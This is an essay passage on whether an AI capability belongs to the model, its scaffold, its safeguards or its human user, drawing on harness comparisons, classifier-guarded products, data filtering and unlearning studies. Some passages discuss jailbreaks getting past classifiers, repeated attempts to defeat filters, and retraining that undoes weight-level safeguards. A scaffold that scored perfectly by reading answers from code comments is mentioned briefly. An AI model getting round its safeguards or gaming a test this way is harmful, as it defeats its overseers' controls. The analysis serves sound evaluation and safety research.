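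If every change of context produced a new bearer, we couldn't compare Notto in the morning with Notto in the evening. Barack and Jaegle reply that some features of a context can vary without producing a new agent-in-context. They compare this to fitting a line, *y = mx + b*, to data, where *x* can vary while *m* and *b* stay fixed and the line remains the same. They don't say which features of a context can vary in this way, so the thesis alone doesn't determine when two test results belong to the same bearer.

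Much of what they say about comparison doesn't depend on the thesis. In their example, A scores 1 on one task and 0 on another, while B scores 0.5 on both. A and B tie if the tasks have equal weight, A wins if the first matters more, and B wins if the second does. This is true whether the scores belong to the agents alone or to the agents together with their contexts.

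## Testing whether a capability lies in the model, the scaffold or both together

People who test AI systems also have to decide what counts as part of the bearer. A system that answers questions or writes programs usually consists of a language model and surrounding software, called a *scaffold* or *harness*. The scaffold gives the model its instructions, keeps notes, runs tools such as a web search, and determines what happens next. When the system succeeds, the scaffold is sometimes mostly responsible, though people usually credit the model.

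The first step is again to list the parts. In *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026) sort them into models, algorithms that pass work around and check results, and tools such as databases and code interpreters. They call a complete choice of models and settings a *configuration*, and note that changing any element can shift the system's performance. A capability is a disposition to succeed at a kind of task, at a stated rate and under stated conditions, so a change in configuration can change which capabilities a system has.

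### What would happen if the model "tried"

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose a conditional analysis on which, roughly, a model can do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks to avoid assuming that a model is an agent. The proposal resembles the simple conditional analysis of dispositions, with trying as the stimulus and success as the manifestation.

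The abilities of interest here are general ones, such as a batter's ability to hit a home run, rather than the ability to hit one off the next pitch. Testing for a general ability requires a set of problems and a rule for what counts as success. Suppose we want to know whether Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If all the test vases come from another dynasty, his score is good evidence about Ming vases only if the two kinds of vase are similar enough.

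Harding and Sharadin also ask what counts as the model. Its core is a mathematical function that takes a list of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that might come next. The function can't read or write text, so it needs a tokenizer to turn text into tokens and a procedure for choosing the next token from the scores. Commercial systems often add standing instructions, filters and connections to other software. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function and treat everything else as background conditions, though they regard this choice as largely conventional.

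On this definition, the core function without a tokenizer is like the battery in a drawer, so we have to specify the scaffold as well. If we name one scaffold and put it in the stimulus, we can test whether a model has a capability, but only with that scaffold. Requiring success with just *some* scaffold would be too generous, because a scaffold could contain a list of the answers, and any model that could pass them on would then have the capability. We can't require success with *every* scaffold either, since a scaffold could throw away whatever the model produces.

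A success is better evidence about the model if a weaker model fails with the same scaffold, because the scaffold then can't be doing the whole task by itself. This is the main reason to test several models with each scaffold.

Harding and Sharadin suggest that we can treat a feature of the scaffold as part of the model to the extent that testers hold it fixed in all their evaluations of that model. Oddly, if every laboratory used the same note-keeping software with a model, the software would be part of the model until one laboratory tried something else. The specificity condition had a similar problem with the household battery. Harding and Sharadin can accept this result because they think the boundary between model and scaffold is conventional, but it means we can't use their rule to determine whether the software contributes to a success.

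They add that a very complex scaffold may amount to a change in the model's architecture, which creates a new model. It seems clearer to keep "model" for the core function and call the model and scaffold together a system. If the combination is also called a "model", the name alone settles whether a capability lies in the model or the scaffold.

"Model" and "system" are easy to mix up. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Harding and Sharadin's analysis as a definition of when a machine learning *system* has a capability. Their own definition is about a model. The conditional is otherwise the same, but if the system includes a scaffold, the capability now belongs to the system rather than to the model.

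Some philosophers choose to attribute dispositions to the larger system rather than to the model alone. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss *language agents*, which combine a language model with files that record observations, goals and plans. In one experiment, a group of these agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One invited every resident to a Valentine's Day party because its initial description included the goal of planning one.

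All the agents in Smallville used the same language model, so their files, rather than the model, explain why this one planned a party and the others didn't. As with the street grid in Manhattan, that alone doesn't make the files part of the bearer. But the agent also consults its files, as Otto consults his notebook. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, a language model can't form memories or carry out long-term plans by itself. If so, the disposition to organise a party over several days belongs to the agent, and the model is one of the agent's parts.

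### Crossing models with scaffolds

The core function always needs some software around it, so testers can't remove the scaffold completely. They can replace one scaffold with another. In a *crossed design*, they test every model with every scaffold on the same tasks. The success rates in this table are invented:

| | Simple scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 20% |
| New model | 30% | 70% |

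The full scaffold adds 10 points to the old model's success rate and 40 to the new model's. The difference is the *interaction*:

*(70 − 30) − (20 − 10) = 30 points.*

A positive interaction means that the new model and the full scaffold improve performance by more together than we would expect from their separate effects. (The interaction between two removals, used earlier to find backup parts, has the opposite sign because it measures damage.)

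The interaction doesn't tell us which combinations have the capability. For that we need a threshold, and changing it changes the answer:

| Required success rate | Combinations that reach it | What is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | All four | Neither upgrade |
| 15% | All except the old model with the simple scaffold | Either upgrade |
| 25% | The new model with either scaffold | The new model |
| 50% | The new model with the full scaffold | Both upgrades |
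| 80% | None | More than these upgrades |

With a 15% threshold, either the new model or the full scaffold is enough, like two batteries in parallel. With a 25% threshold, it is natural to attribute the capability to the new model and treat the scaffold as background. With a 50% threshold, both upgrades are needed, as with the parts of the lamp. Two people who disagree about whether the capability belongs to the model or the combination may therefore agree about all four measurements and be using different thresholds.

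These conclusions apply only to the models and scaffolds in the table. If a later model scored 60% with the simple scaffold, it would pass the 50% threshold without the full one. The table also doesn't show what the full scaffold could do without a model, or with a trivial substitute such as a program that answers at random. That test is worth running whenever the scaffold contains a lot of specialised knowledge.

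Whether there is an interaction can depend on whether gains are measured in percentage points or as ratios. If the new model had scored 60% with the full scaffold, the interaction would still be 20 points, but there would be no interaction in ratio terms because the scaffold would have doubled both models' success rates. Limits on the score can also create or hide an interaction. A model that already scores 95% can gain at most 5 points from a better scaffold, so a weaker model may appear to benefit more.

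The interaction is also harder to measure than a single success rate, because it combines the errors of four success rates. With 100 independent tasks per combination, the 30-point interaction has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points. With 30 tasks per combination, the margin is about 29 points, so the true interaction could be close to zero. Giving every combination the same tasks usually helps, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks then affects all four scores.

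One could also divide the 60-point improvement using Shapley values, giving 35 points to the new model and 25 to the full scaffold, but these shares don't show which combinations pass.

A crossed design helps assess a common argument about databases. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, considers a model that scores well on finding information when it can search a database but often makes things up when it can't, and concludes that the score "was measuring the database, not the model". But switching off the database shows only that the system needs it. To find out whether the model also contributes, we would leave the database on and use a weaker model. If the score falls, the first model was contributing something, such as choosing good searches or recognising the relevant passage.

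Reynolds also distinguishes scaffolds that extend an agent's capability from those that substitute for a missing one. A crossed comparison can help tell them apart. If a scaffold brings weak and strong models to the same high score, it may be substituting for whatever the weak ones lack. If it helps only the strong models, it depends on something they already have. Equal scores close to 100% aren't conclusive, though, since harder tasks might separate the models again.

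The number of combinations grows quickly. Three models, four scaffolds and five sets of tools give 60 combinations, even before varying each scaffold's settings. Gravara and colleagues note the same growth in systems assembled from many components. In their three case studies, such systems came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the accuracy of single models while reducing costs by up to 71%. So if the threshold for a capability is set slightly lower, either a single large model or a collection of cheaper parts can have it.

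### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

A result from September 2026 showed how much a harness can matter. The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores with two harnesses.

The Standard harness carries forward the notes a model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (*compaction*). ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested both harnesses at six levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting that affects how much a model reasons before it acts.

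| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best-known figures are the highest scores with the Standard harness (62.7%) and the Provider Adapter (99.9%). They come from different levels of reasoning effort, so the gap between them doesn't exactly measure the effect of the harness. At the same level of effort, the Provider Adapter added between 35.9 and 80.5 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

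This crossed design varies the harness and the level of effort but includes only one model. Going from no effort to maximum effort added 27.5 points with the Standard harness and 1.9 with the Provider Adapter. Astra had only 3.3 points left to gain with the Provider Adapter, so the small increase doesn't show that effort hardly matters there. More effort didn't always help with the Standard harness, where the score at low effort was half the score at no effort.

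If the threshold is 50%, Astra has the capability with the Standard harness at the three highest levels of effort, and with the Provider Adapter at every level. If the threshold is 90%, it has the capability only with the Provider Adapter. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline, so it isn't simply the proportion of games solved. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which would fall below a 50% threshold.

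Cost can also change the result. Every run with the Standard harness cost more than $26,000, while four of the six runs with the Provider Adapter cost less than $20,000. If the capability being tested is playing these games well on a budget of $20,000, none of the Standard runs demonstrates it.

OpenAI had argued in July that testing with ARC Prize's official harness understated its models' abilities. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with reasoning retained and compaction enabled. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

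On this account, the official harness masked the model's capability by repeatedly discarding its intermediate work. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair. ARC Prize also says that the Standard harness supplies all the information a model needs and leaves what to write down up to the model.

Both positions are reasonable because they concern different dispositions. The first is to play well with only the notes the model chose to keep, and the second is to play well with its earlier reasoning as well. A company choosing a system for long tasks will probably care more about the second, since OpenAI says it uses these settings in its own products. Someone who wants to know how well a model selects what to remember has good reason to use the Standard harness.

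The Standard harness is also a scaffold, and it limits what Astra can use. Much of what the Provider Adapter preserves is Astra's own reasoning. The score therefore can't be divided into 62.7% for the model and the rest for the scaffold.

Another widely shared comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. TNW notes that Astra got its score with the Provider Adapter and Sol with the Standard harness. The comparison therefore changes both the model and the harness. When both use the Standard harness, Astra, the newer model, still scores far higher, at 62.7% against 7.8%.

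To calculate the interaction, we would also need Sol's score with the Provider Adapter on the same games. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by 35.9 points. If it raised Sol's by the same amount, Sol would score 43.7% and the interaction would be zero. A lower score would mean that Astra benefited more. We can't use OpenAI's figure of 38.3% for Sol's score, because it comes from the public games and OpenAI ran the test itself.

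A full crossed comparison may be impossible here. The Provider Adapter relies on features that OpenAI designed for its own models, so a model from another company would need a different adapter. We can still compare the models by running each one with the adapter its own provider supports, but a difference in performance could then come from the adapters.

ARC Prize also tried Astra with a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find its way, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize says these results show the combined performance of the model and its tools.

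However, testers should treat the tools they supply differently from the tools Astra makes. Astra wrote the programs during the task, so they are like a beaver's dam. The testers supplied the place to run them, so it is part of the scaffold. If testers replaced Astra with a weaker model, they should keep the place to run programs but delete Astra's programs, because leaving them in would give the weaker model a scaffold that Astra didn't start with.

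### A small model in an expert scaffold

A capability can also come almost entirely from the scaffold. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tested a very small language model on a program of about 550 lines in which they had planted nine security flaws. The full system combined several copies of the model with pattern-matching rules, handmade test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. It found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop.

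The researchers then switched off the pattern matching, the handmade inputs and a step that standardised the labels for the flaws. In this autonomous configuration, the model pointed to two of the nine faulty lines. It failed to produce an input that triggered any of the flaws when the program ran.

Riegler and colleagues conclude that the capability is a property of the model, the scaffold and the evaluation protocol together. The protocol does affect the result, since the same autonomous system scores 2 out of 9 when it has to point to a line and 0 out of 9 when it has to trigger the flaw. But pointing to a line and triggering a flaw are different responses, so the two scores measure different dispositions. Once we say which disposition we mean, we don't need to count the protocol as part of its bearer.

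It is also unclear whether the model is part of the bearer in the full system. According to the researchers' breakdown, the pattern matching and handmade inputs accounted for seven of the nine flaws. Another component had already found the only flaw credited to the model's own citation. The researchers attribute the success on this target to the scaffold. If they are right, the model may be no more part of the bearer than the pebble taped to the lamp.

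Their main comparison can't confirm this, because it keeps the model and changes the scaffold. It shows that the model fails without the handmade components. Running the scaffold without the model would directly test whether those components fail too.

The people who built the scaffold also contributed a lot to its success. They revised it over five versions while testing it on the same nine flaws, and an early version got a perfect score by reading the answers in the program's comments. The researchers therefore don't claim that the system would find every flaw in other software. They put more weight on the gap between the two configurations. But they didn't vary the size of the model, so the gap doesn't show what a stronger model could do unaided.

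The same paper cites a much broader comparison by Liu and colleagues, who kept the model fixed and compared publicly ranked harnesses on 89 command-line tasks. The success rate ranged from about 20% to 80%, so whether the model passes a 50% threshold depends on the harness.

This fourfold range covers one model across many harnesses, like a single row of a crossed table. It shows that harnesses matter for this model, but not whether they matter equally for others. A range also tends to grow as people test more harnesses, because a new result can only widen it or leave it unchanged. The typical difference between two harnesses could be much smaller than 60 points.

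Results like these make failures hard to interpret, because a model that fails with three scaffolds may succeed with a fourth. Riegler and colleagues describe a developer's evaluation as a lower bound, because someone with a better scaffold may get more out of the same model. A success shows that the model and scaffold together can do the task, but attributing it to the model still requires evidence that the same scaffold would have failed with a weaker model.

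The word "reliably" in Harding and Sharadin's analysis also needs careful interpretation when the capability is dangerous. Riegler and colleagues report that, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a restricted Anthropic model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts. Few people would call that reliable, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success, so for some purposes a success-rate threshold well below 30% is appropriate.

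### People as parts of the system

A model can help a person do a task that the model couldn't do alone. Harding and Sharadin distinguish the claim that a model can do something from the claim that someone can do it *using* the model. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malicious software with the help of a model that can't create it by itself.

Researchers can test such a claim by comparing people who have a model with similar people who don't. In a laboratory trial with 153 beginners, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that 5.2% of those with mid-2025 language models completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

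These percentages fit 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76, a difference of about one person. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6 in favour of the models. The trial gives no evidence that the models helped people complete the task, but it doesn't rule out that they nearly doubled the success rate. If having the capability requires a success rate above about 15%, the trial suggests that beginners with these models lacked it.

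A success rate among people also differs from the success rate of one system. If 5% of a group succeed, one person in 20 may be able to do the task almost every time, or each person may have had a 5% chance. Researchers can give an AI model the same task many times from the same starting point, but a person learns from the first attempt, so it is harder to tell which explanation is right for people.

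A crossed design can also vary people instead of models, for example by testing beginners and experts, each with and without a language model. Experts might benefit more because they can recognise bad advice, or less because they already know what the model would tell them. The trial covers only beginners, so it can't show whether the effect depends on skill.

Newer models could also change the result, and no randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. The finding is about beginners working with models that are now more than a year old, so we shouldn't extend it to later models or more experienced people without further tests.

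### Safe agents that become unsafe together

Testing each component separately can miss a capability that only the combination has. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes this familiar point by representing a system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules, each specifying that certain capabilities together produce another.

Suppose that one software agent can read a company's customer records (*r*) and another can send messages outside the company (*s*). There is one rule:

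*{r, s} → l,*

where *l* is the capability to leak customer records. The rule applies only when both *r* and *s* are present.

The *closure* of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything one can reach from it. To find it, we start with the set, add whatever the rules produce, and repeat until nothing new appears. In the example:

- cl({r}) = {r}
- cl({s}) = {s}
- cl({r, s}) = {r, s, l}

If leaking records is forbidden, a set is safe when its closure doesn't contain *l*. Each agent's set is then safe, but their union isn't. This example proves Spera's theorem that combining two safe sets can give an unsafe one. If every rule needed only one capability, combining safe sets would always give a safe set, because at least one agent could reach alone anything the agents could reach together.

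Spera also shows that every subset of a safe set of capabilities is safe. The capability to reach something forbidden is therefore monotone, meaning that a set that has it keeps it when more capabilities are added. The *minimal* unsafe sets correspond to the minimal bearers of this capability, and a group of agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set.

Suppose the second agent can also publish web pages (*p*) and that, under a second rule, *r* and *p* together produce *l*. Excluding the trivial case of an agent that can already leak records, the minimal unsafe sets are {*r*, *s*} and {*r*, *p*}. Removing *r* prevents both kinds of leak. If the company wants to keep *r*, it has to remove both *s* and *p*, because they are alternatives, like the two batteries in the lamp.

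Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon was already known in logic and computer security, and that the example is deliberately simple. The example shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. In a study of 900 recorded runs from two public collections of tasks, 42.6% of the runs contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. But the runs were mostly everyday uses of software tools, so the figure doesn't measure how often a combination is dangerous.

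The theorem also assumes that the agents can combine their capabilities. An agent that reads records and an agent that sends messages can do nothing together without a connection. If we represent that connection as *c* and change the rule to {*r*, *s*, *c*} → *l*, then *r* and *s* are safe together until someone adds *c*. The scaffold often provides this connection, and a test that covers only the agents will leave it out.

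Another assumption is that a system never loses a capability it has reached. Under this assumption, adding a part can never make an unsafe system safe, although people add monitors and filters to do this. We can represent a filter by deleting a rule or a capability, but the basic framework doesn't let us represent it as an added capability that blocks others.

In the basic theorem, capabilities are also either present or absent. In practice, an agent may leak records once in a thousand runs alone and once in ten when paired with another agent. Whether this counts as two safe agents forming an unsafe pair depends on how much risk we accept. The conclusion from the invented table also depends on the threshold, since reaching 50% requires both the new model and the full scaffold, but reaching 15% requires only one of them. Spera outlines a probabilistic version of the theorem but lists it as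 future work.

Finally, a closure calculation covers only the rules someone has listed. If the company doesn't realise that publishing a web page is another way to leak records, its list will omit that rule, and the calculation will show that *r* and *p* are safe together. The calculation can find surprising consequences of the listed rules, but discovering a missing rule may require running the agents together and watching what they do.

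## Attributing a capability to a model with safeguards

Developers sometimes add a part to an AI system to remove a capability. For example, a filter may block requests for help with computer attacks, even though the model could give that help. If the filter works, the model has a disposition that the whole system seems to lack, which is the reverse of the lamp circuit.

### One model sold as two products

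On 1 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), these are two configurations of one model with "identical model weights". Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds. The two products differ in the safeguards around the weights.

Fable's safeguard against cyber misuse works in two stages. A *probe* monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags conversations related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then classifies the flagged conversations, and the safeguard uses both results to determine whether to block them. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers the blocked requests.

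According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, people can use Fable to find flaws in software. But the safeguards redirect requests to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), to test a network by attacking it, or to search compiled programs for flaws. They also redirect requests for research and development in the life sciences. Vetted professionals in these fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser restrictions.

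Mythos is Fable with safeguards that Anthropic calls "more permissive". Anthropic says in another passage that Mythos "has no safeguards", but that is less accurate. For a life scientist with access to Mythos, Anthropic relaxes only the biology safeguards. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and in its tests Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Fable and Mythos share the effects of this training because they have the same weights.

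For the cyber tests, Anthropic turned Mythos's safeguards off. In one test, the model started from known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser, without some of the browser's usual protections, and tried to turn them into working exploits. It succeeded in 245 of 250 trials (98%). Anthropic reports no such score for Fable. The classifiers fired consistently on all of Fable's cyber capability tests, so Anthropic concludes that Fable performs nearly identically to Opus 4.8 on them.

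This amounts to a removal test. Without the probe and the classifier, the model writes the exploits, but the complete product responds much as Opus 4.8 would. The new model contributes little to those responses except the internal activity that the probe reads.

Safeguards can also lower scores on ordinary tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable, and says that redirecting some tasks to Opus models probably reduced Fable's scores. At a threshold of 50%, both products have the capability the test measures, but at 60%, only Mythos does. Anthropic gives no margin of error for these scores, so chance may account for some of the gap.

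### Whether Fable can write exploits

Suppose the capability is writing a working exploit in at least 90% of the Firefox trials when a user asks for one. Mythos with its safeguards off has this capability. Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, succeeded in only 52.4% of trials, so Fable presumably falls well short of 90% when Opus 4.8 answers in its place. People can agree on all this and still disagree about whether Fable has the capability.

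One answer is that Fable lacks the capability and only the model inside it has it. This answer depends on Handfield and Bird's premise that a lasting interferer inside an object changes what the object itself is disposed to do. We often talk about machines this way, as when we say that a lorry with a speed limiter can't do 130 kilometres an hour, even if its engine is powerful enough.

Someone who accepts Tugby's conditions for intrinsic finks and masks would say instead that Fable has the capability but its own classifiers block it. The weights are a part of Fable that we would ordinarily think confers the capability, and Anthropic can switch off the classifiers without adding anything to the rest. This view assumes that such a blocker leaves the disposition of the whole in place. A drawback is that Fable would have the capability whether its classifiers caught every harmful request or only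 half of them, so the verdict doesn't help anyone decide whether to sell it to the public.

We can also ask separately about the weights, the weights with the classifiers, and the product as a particular customer receives it. This assumes that answering those questions leaves nothing more to find out about whether "Fable 5.1" can write exploits. That seems right, because the people who give the other two answers expect the same responses to the same requests. But separate answers don't help us apply a rule about any "model with" a certain capability until someone says which of the three the rule covers.

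Whichever answer we choose, we have to specify the stimulus. A *jailbreak* is a way of making requests that gets past the safeguards without altering them. If a jailbreak works, the product as it stands gives the forbidden response to that stimulus, so even on Handfield and Bird's view it is disposed to do so. Anthropic considers jailbreaking Fable "extremely difficult, though not impossible". It would therefore be more accurate to say that Fable lacks the capability for people who ask in ways the classifiers catch.

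The required success rate matters too. Suppose a classifier misses one harmful request in 1,000, and each miss is independent of the others. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts then has a chance of

*1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

of getting at least one through. Closing an account after a few blocked requests would make this much harder, so the rules for closing accounts are also part of the safeguard.

A response that gets past the safeguards may not show the capability. Riegler and colleagues made 225 automated attempts to get harmful help from each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Language models scored 60.9% of the attempts on GPT-4o and 40.0% of those on Claude Sonnet 4 as successes. One of the researchers then read every apparent success and found usable harmful content in 45.8% of all 225 attempts on GPT-4o and in none of those on Claude Sonnet 4. Many of the apparent successes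 with Claude were refusals written in the requested format.

Only one person did this reading, and where to draw the line is a matter of judgement. Three automated graders using a published scoring scheme classified between 1.9% and 11.6% of Claude's responses as harmful, but all three classified GPT-4o's responses as harmful far more often. Stating the response precisely is therefore important, because "complies with the request" and "gives instructions that would work" are different manifestations.

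### What undoing a safeguard adds or takes away

A developer can put a filter around a model, train the model to refuse, or leave dangerous knowledge out of its training data. All three may produce the same unhelpful answer. Checking whether undoing the safeguard only removes something or also adds something new helps show whether the capability was there all along.

The simplest safeguard is a separate filter, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model keeps whatever underlies the capability, and someone can switch the filter off without teaching the model anything. The filter therefore masks the model's disposition. It isn't a fink in the strict sense, because a request doesn't make the model lose its ability. Fable's probe reads the model's internal activity, but the probe still isn't part of the model, since Mythos has the same weights.

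Refusal training is harder to classify because it changes the model's weights, so developers can't remove the refusals and leave the rest exactly as it was. They instead test a *helpful-only* version, made without the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot in several of its tests on biological weapons because refusals would have lowered the scores.

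This is good but indirect evidence about what Mythos could do without its refusals, because the helpful-only snapshot is a closely related model, not Mythos with a part removed. Anthropic says the snapshot still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. It also made overconfident scientific claims, a fault that may be more pronounced than in the final model.

Harding and Sharadin's analysis of capability supports treating a refusal as a mask, because a model that refuses hasn't "tried" in their sense. A model can refuse a task whether or not it could have done it, so a refusal alone doesn't show whether it has the capability.

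Better evidence comes from retraining models on text unrelated to the restricted subject. If a model can answer biology questions again after training on text without relevant biology in it, it must already have had the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Deep Ignorance*. One of their safeguards was *circuit breaking*, which is applied after the main training and disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly lost its effect when they trained the model further on unrelated encyclopaedia articles. Models that had never seen the biology texts didn't improve at all.

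This result shows that a safeguard in the weights can mask a capability rather than remove it. It doesn't show that the same is true of every model that refuses, because circuit breaking isn't refusal training.

### Models that never learned

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, to make the models that had never seen the texts. They first listed terms common in papers on dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training data. A looser version used a classifier in the last stage of training to restore some harmless documents.

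The filtered models scored no better than chance on one version of a test of weapons-related biology knowledge, and about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material using about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtering remained effective, and it lasted more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training.

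The test covered harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones, so it doesn't directly measure whether a model could help make a weapon. A filtered model could also answer well when its prompt included a passage containing the answer, because it could still read even though it lacked the knowledge. If the stimulus includes the passage, we are asking about a different disposition, just as we are when the stimulus for a loose battery includes a wire and a socket.

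Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, later found that filtered models can relearn quickly. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed the documents most related to medicine, which made up 20% of the training text, and trained models with up to about 1 billion weights on the rest. They then retrained these models on medical papers until the models predicted new medical text as well as an unfiltered model did.

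They also tried two ways of adding to the filter. One was *unlearning*, which disrupts the model's handling of medical text after the main training. The other was *suppression*, which takes an occasional step during the main training that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. A further method filtered individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. These are the results for the largest models:

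| Method | Increase in error on medical questions before retraining | Medical text needed to catch up, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

Error here means how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, compared with an unfiltered model. Unlearning raised error the most, so anyone who tested the models only before retraining would have judged it the best safeguard. But it barely slowed relearning, while with suppression, relearning took about 20 times as much text as with filtering alone. A poor score therefore doesn't show whether a capability is absent or masked.

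All the models caught up, and even the most resistant one needed only about 0.01% as much text as its original training had used. This does not directly contradict O'Brien and colleagues' result, though it seems to, because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi's threshold was based on how well a model predicted medical papers, which can improve partly because the model learns how such papers are usually written, while O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about particular facts. The studies also used models of different sizes and filtered out different subjects, so neither gives a general figure for how long a filtered model will resist.

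Quick relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge was hidden all along. A Spanish speaker can learn Portuguese quickly without having known it before. Similarly, a filtered model has grammar, general science and much ordinary biology to build on. In Vetter's terms, it has a potentiality to acquire the capability. Retraining it on the missing texts adds information to the weights, so the retraining doesn't meet Tugby's condition that one can remove the obstacle without adding anything.

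It is harder to teach medicine to a suppressed model than to one that never saw the texts, so suppression seems to interfere with learning medicine as well as with answering medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi don't yet know why, and they tested only small models on a harmless subject.

| Safeguard | What undoing it involves | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filter | Switching it off, which adds no knowledge | A mask on the model |
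| Refusal training | Changing the weights, perhaps without adding any relevant knowledge | Usually a mask inside the model |
| Filtered training data | Teaching the model the missing material, or supplying it with the request | An absence |

### How developers and the law draw the line

In its system card, Anthropic judges capability mainly on the less restricted versions of the model, and then asks whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It says that the model's capability without safeguards is "most relevant to our risk assessment". The version it tests depends on the question:

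| Question | What Anthropic tested |
|---|---|
| Can the model carry out cyberattacks? | Mythos with safeguards off |
| Can it help to make known biological weapons? | Several snapshots, including a helpful-only one |
| Can it do the biological design work behind novel weapons? | The final version of Mythos |
| Do the safeguards block harmful cyber requests? | Fable's classifiers |

As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, though it admits that it is hard to be sure whether a model passes this threshold. It applies classifiers, access controls and security against theft of the weights, and considers the remaining risk low but not negligible. Where such protections are already in place, Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed the threshold.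 This is sensible for managing risk, but a decision to apply safeguards therefore doesn't show that the model has the capability.

OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision in its 2025 system card for ChatGPT Agent, which O'Brien and colleagues quote. It decided to treat "this launch" as high capability in biology and chemistry. A launch is the release of a product, whereas Anthropic's thresholds describe what a *model* can do. The wording alone doesn't show that the companies test different things, but it could lead readers to confuse the model with the product, a confusion that Fable and Mythos illustrate.

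The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for AI systems. As Riegler and colleagues explain, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had obligations since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about such a model, evaluate it, and restrict its availability if necessary. The Act's requirement to withstand deliberate manipulation applies instead to high-risk systems. A later law postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

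The Act also has a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet. The framework defines two tiers of cyber risk by what a model can do. A model in the lower tier can give meaningful technical help with known methods of attack, while one in the higher tier can run whole operations by itself and develop new methods. Anthropic puts Mythos in the lower tier but says it is getting closer to the higher one.

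Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. The original provider must then give the company documentation and access for testing. Riegler and colleagues argue that this still leaves out many people who build scaffolds. The duties may not apply to someone who builds a powerful scaffold for internal use and never puts it on the market.

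Commission guidance from July 2025 has a similar gap. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used for the original training. Adding a scaffold uses no training compute, and relearning may use very little, since Glarou and Jaggi's most resistant model caught up after training on about 0.01% as much text as in its original training. If the same is true of larger models and dangerous subjects, someone could restore a missing capability while staying far below the Commission's threshold.

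### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted the predecessors of the September models. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the predecessors were also one underlying model with different safeguards, and Fable 5 passed risky requests to Opus 4.8.

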